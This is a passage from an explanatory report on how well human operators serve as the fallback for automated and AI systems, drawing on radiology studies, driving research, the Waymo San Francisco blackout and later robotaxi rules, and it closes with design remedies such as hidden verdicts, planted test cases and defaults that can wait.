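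The requirements apply to systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The technical standards that would help companies show compliance are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

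## How well do human operators perform as the fallback?

Human operators are often a weaker fallback than a system's designers assume, partly because automation changes their job. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, gives the classic explanation. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, including the hardest cases, to operators. The rest of the time, operators mostly watch, so they get little practice at doing the work. They then have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation.

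Bainbridge added that people's attention slips after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

The three-way rule in the running example fits this pattern, because people review only the events with two votes. The rule looked good on the assumption that reviewers make no mistakes.

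### Over-reliance on the machine's verdict

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

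This was a simulated reading session, and Sánchez classes such experiments as preliminary evidence. Training may not solve the problem. In another trial Sánchez reviews, wrong advice from a language model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

People can also rely on a model too little. In a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning, doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

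In the running example, suppose a reviewer who examines an event carefully is right 95% of the time. For the events with two votes, careful review catches 231 of the 243 threats and wrongly blocks about 360 harmless events. If the reviewer instead accepts the detectors' majority vote in half of the cases without looking, the system catches 6 more threats but wrongly blocks about 3,700 harmless events. The company still pays for a review of every case, but half of those reviews correct none of the detectors' mistakes.

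### When an AI reads first

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested how radiologists respond to a first opinion from an AI. They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers and judged both breasts of every woman, which gave 1,760 observations. The first reader was a commercial AI system in about half of the cases and one of five other radiologists in the rest. The second readers saw the first reader's marks, could dismiss them or add new ones, and made the final decision.

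In the table, sensitivity is the detection rate, and specificity is the share of cancer-free breasts that the readers correctly cleared.

| First reader | Sensitivity, first reader alone | Final sensitivity | Specificity, first reader alone | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

The AI raised many more false alarms than the radiologists. The second readers removed some of them, but not enough to close the gap.

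The AI and the radiologists found about the same share of cancers on their own, so their detection rates don't explain the difference in sensitivity. The second readers dismissed 13 correct flags from the AI and none from a radiologist. The published figures imply that the second readers missed about 29 cancers after an AI first reader, counting each cancer once for every reader who missed it. If they had kept the 13 correct flags, final sensitivity would have been about 92%, slightly higher than after a human first reader.

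Distrust of AI can't explain all of these dismissals, because in six of the 13 cases the second reader didn't know the flag came from an AI. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that some tumours were hard to see, that the AI's boxes were imprecise, or that its many false alarms had overloaded the readers.

The second readers didn't defer to the AI in general. After accounting for whether the first opinion was correct, their odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI. Telling them who had read first raised the share of readings in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. They were best at rejecting errors that are easy to recognise. For example, they corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses.

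The sample limits how far these figures apply to real screening. About 39% of the women had cancer, compared with well under 1% in a screening programme, so the readers had reason to expect cancer and may have been unusually alert. The readers also had no earlier mammograms for comparison. Reweighted to a realistic cancer rate, the results correspond to recalling 17% to 21% of cases, several times the rate in the British programme that Sharma and colleagues studied. The comparison between AI and human first readers is more reliable than the absolute rates because both groups had a similar mix of cases.

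The result also applies only to one AI system at one threshold, which the researchers set so that the AI's sensitivity would match the radiologists' average. An AI with fewer false alarms might have done as well as a human first reader. The study was done at one centre, and one of the researchers worked for the AI's manufacturer.

### Slow recovery of attention

An operator who takes over needs time to work out what is happening. In a 2014 driving simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel about a kilometre.

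The pilots near Perpignan had only about a minute, and people differ widely in how long they need to take over. Eriksson and Stanton reported in 2017 that drivers without time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds just to resume control. A handover timed for the average driver will therefore be too fast for many.

Many driverless cars rely on remote staff, who usually advise the car rather than steer it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, is based on answers from seven companies. Among the companies that gave a figure, average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. All seven said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But American accident investigators found that a Waymo robotaxi illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote operator gave it incorrect information. A human fallback can therefore introduce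 errors, so the system needs to check human advice too.

### Rare events

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures, much as airport staff search X-rayed bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

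Missing that many threats could undo much of the benefit of human review in the running example. Only 3.3% of the events with two votes are threats. If reviewers missed 30% of those threats, the system would miss 101 threats in total, about as many as one detector alone. The majority rule, which blocks these events automatically, misses 28. If a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms, sending the two-vote events to people is better than blocking them only if reviewers miss fewer than about 6% of the threats among them. That limit assumes that reviews cost nothing and that reviewers release every harmless event, so the real limit is lower.

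### Loss of skill

The best-known recent evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy. A common measure of doctors' performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that in one study, this share fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%, in examinations done without AI after the doctors had begun to use AI routinely.

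The study compared two periods without a control group, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. Sánchez therefore treats the drop as a signal that needs confirmation.

In a randomised trial that Sánchez also reviews, AI assistance raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic's results with AI could therefore improve while its doctors get worse at working without it, and the clinic would notice the decline only if it also measured their unassisted performance.

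Some skills seem to fade faster than others. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could still fly the aircraft by hand reasonably well, but they had more trouble keeping track of its position and recognising instrument failures, which are diagnostic skills that a fallback operator needs.

### San Francisco loses power

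The four problems so far affect one operator at a time. A shared event can also overwhelm all the operators at once, which is a common-cause failure of the human fallback.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop. If a car is unsure, it may ask a remote employee to confirm that it can proceed, and it waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had far fewer cars.

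In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) gives more detail:

- Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area.
- At about 3 pm, it began to recall some cars because its own facilities had lost power.
- At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers took longer.
- At about 5:55 pm, it suspended the service.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, though not all were at dark signals. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the other cases, someone had to retrieve the car.

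So the power cut made junctions harder for every car in the area and flooded remote assistance agents with requests. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 of these agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If 829 cars each sent one request at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents would need about six minutes to answer them all, even if they ignored every other city. By then, some of the first cars would have reached another junction with its traffic lights out.

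A second human channel, Waymo's hotline for emergency services, also reached capacity. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

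The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. The agency warns that its records are incomplete and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having problems.

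The cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

### Later incidents and new rules

On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at the same time in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads. Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. One passenger waited 30 minutes to reach a customer representative, according to a journalist quoted by the Australian Computer Society (ACS).

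In April, California adopted new rules that require autonomous vehicle companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). If officials close off an emergency zone, companies have two minutes after receiving the message to direct their cars out. The state can also limit the size of a company's fleet. The rules set qualifications and training for remote staff, but the agency's summary doesn't mention a limit on how long a car may wait for them to answer.

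The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Three days later, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. The mayor then asked the state to make companies prove before deployment that their cars can handle large crowds and unusual traffic. The president of the local firefighters' union said that when the first car in a line can't handle a situation, the cars behind it get stuck too.

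Texas will also require robotaxi companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

### What people add

People are still useful as a fallback because they can often get information that the models lack. On the evening of the power cut, anyone following the local news knew that a whole district had no electricity, while a car had to interpret each dark traffic signal separately. A fraud reviewer can phone the customer, and a security analyst can ask a colleague whether an odd login was theirs.

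People also tend to make different mistakes from models. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, the AI missed eight cancers, which averaged about 10 mm across, and seven of them appeared as masses. The 15 cancers that at least one radiologist missed averaged 16 mm and more often appeared as subtle asymmetries. First and second readers agreed in 93% of cases when both were radiologists and in 80% when the first was the AI, though the AI's extra false alarms explain part of this gap. The numbers of missed cancers are small, but a designer looking for diversity would want this pattern.

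Second readers corrected many errors even under imperfect conditions. Across both kinds of first reader, they found 20 of the 52 cancers the first reader had missed and cleared 193 of 394 false alarms. The experienced arbitrators in the Danish screening programme did better, and they didn't have to decide within seconds.

Waymo's remote assistance also seems to work well on ordinary days. The company says its staff usually answer promptly. But all seven companies in Markey's investigation refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, so outsiders can't judge how close a service is to being overloaded.

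### Hiding the verdict until the person has judged

A reviewer who hasn't seen the detectors' votes can't copy them. The system can therefore record the reviewer's own decision before showing the votes, and then allow a change. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar step in the Swedish MASAI trial, where radiologists first read each mammogram without the AI's marks and then with them. The trial didn't test this step separately, so its good results don't show how much the step contributed.

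Reviewing a case twice takes longer. Even when the detectors' votes are hidden, a reviewer who receives only suspicious events will guess that the detectors flagged them. Mixing in some events that the detectors cleared makes this guess less reliable.

After the first judgement, the reviewer should probably learn where each opinion came from, since readers in Sossavi and colleagues' experiment corrected more errors when they knew who had read first. The company can also use the recorded first decisions to measure automation bias, which would show up as reviewers nearly always changing their minds to match the detectors, even when the detectors are wrong.

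### Planted test cases

Airport X-ray machines insert images of fictional weapons into pictures of real bags. A screening system can likewise add known threats to the review queue. This makes threats less rare for the reviewer and measures how many the reviewer misses. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short blocks with many targets and immediate feedback helped volunteers keep finding targets once targets became rare again.

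In the running example, adding 800 planted threats would raise the share of threats among reviewed events from 3.3% to about 13%. At three minutes each, they would add 40 hours to about 370 hours of review. Far fewer are needed if the only aim is to check a reviewer. If a reviewer finds all of 49 planted threats, the company can be 95% confident that the reviewer's true miss rate for such threats is below 6%. In the example, review stops being worthwhile at a 6% miss rate.

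If the planted cases are all old attacks, or if reviewers learn to recognise them, the miss rate measured by the test will be too low. The system also has to remove each planted case before anyone blocks a customer because of it.

### Regular manual practice

Operators keep their skills by using them. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. A screening company could have each reviewer label a batch of ordinary events every week without help from the detectors. The detectors can still check these events afterwards, so the practice needn't reduce protection.

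Casner and colleagues' results suggest practising diagnosis as well as routine decisions. For example, reviewers could rehearse how to tell that a detector is stuck or work from raw events when the usual summary is missing. There is little evidence on how much practice is enough. A company can find out how much its own staff need by regularly testing them without the AI, which would also reveal the kind of decline the colonoscopy study found.

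### Staffing for surges

A company can't afford one remote operator per car, so it has to plan for surges in other ways. It can train other employees to help, keep a separate team for emergency services, and deal with the most harmful delays first. After the power cut, Waymo set up a triage system for operational problems and gave its hotline staff more training, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

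Preventing duplicate requests can help more than hiring more operators. If 800 cars send requests about the same power cut, one person can answer for all of them. Waymo's staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. An alert also warns staff when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase. However, one wrong answer then affects every car in the region, so a second person should confirm such decisions.

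The company should also decide in advance when to reduce service. If Waymo had set a limit on waiting times, it might have stopped accepting rides soon after 5 pm. San Francisco wants the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans in exercises with public agencies.

### A default that can wait

The most robust remedy is to make a quick human reply unnecessary. Some companies' cars pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. A file scanner can hold a suspicious file until someone has time to look at it. In both cases, a slow answer is inconvenient but doesn't create a new danger.

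Whether a default is safe can depend on how many components use it at once. One car waiting at a junction causes a short delay, but dozens can block an ambulance, and cars can't pull over once the kerb is full. Similarly, holding every file at a hospital during an outage may be harmful even though holding one is not. Designers should test the default with the whole fleet or queue in that state for as long as a real emergency might last.
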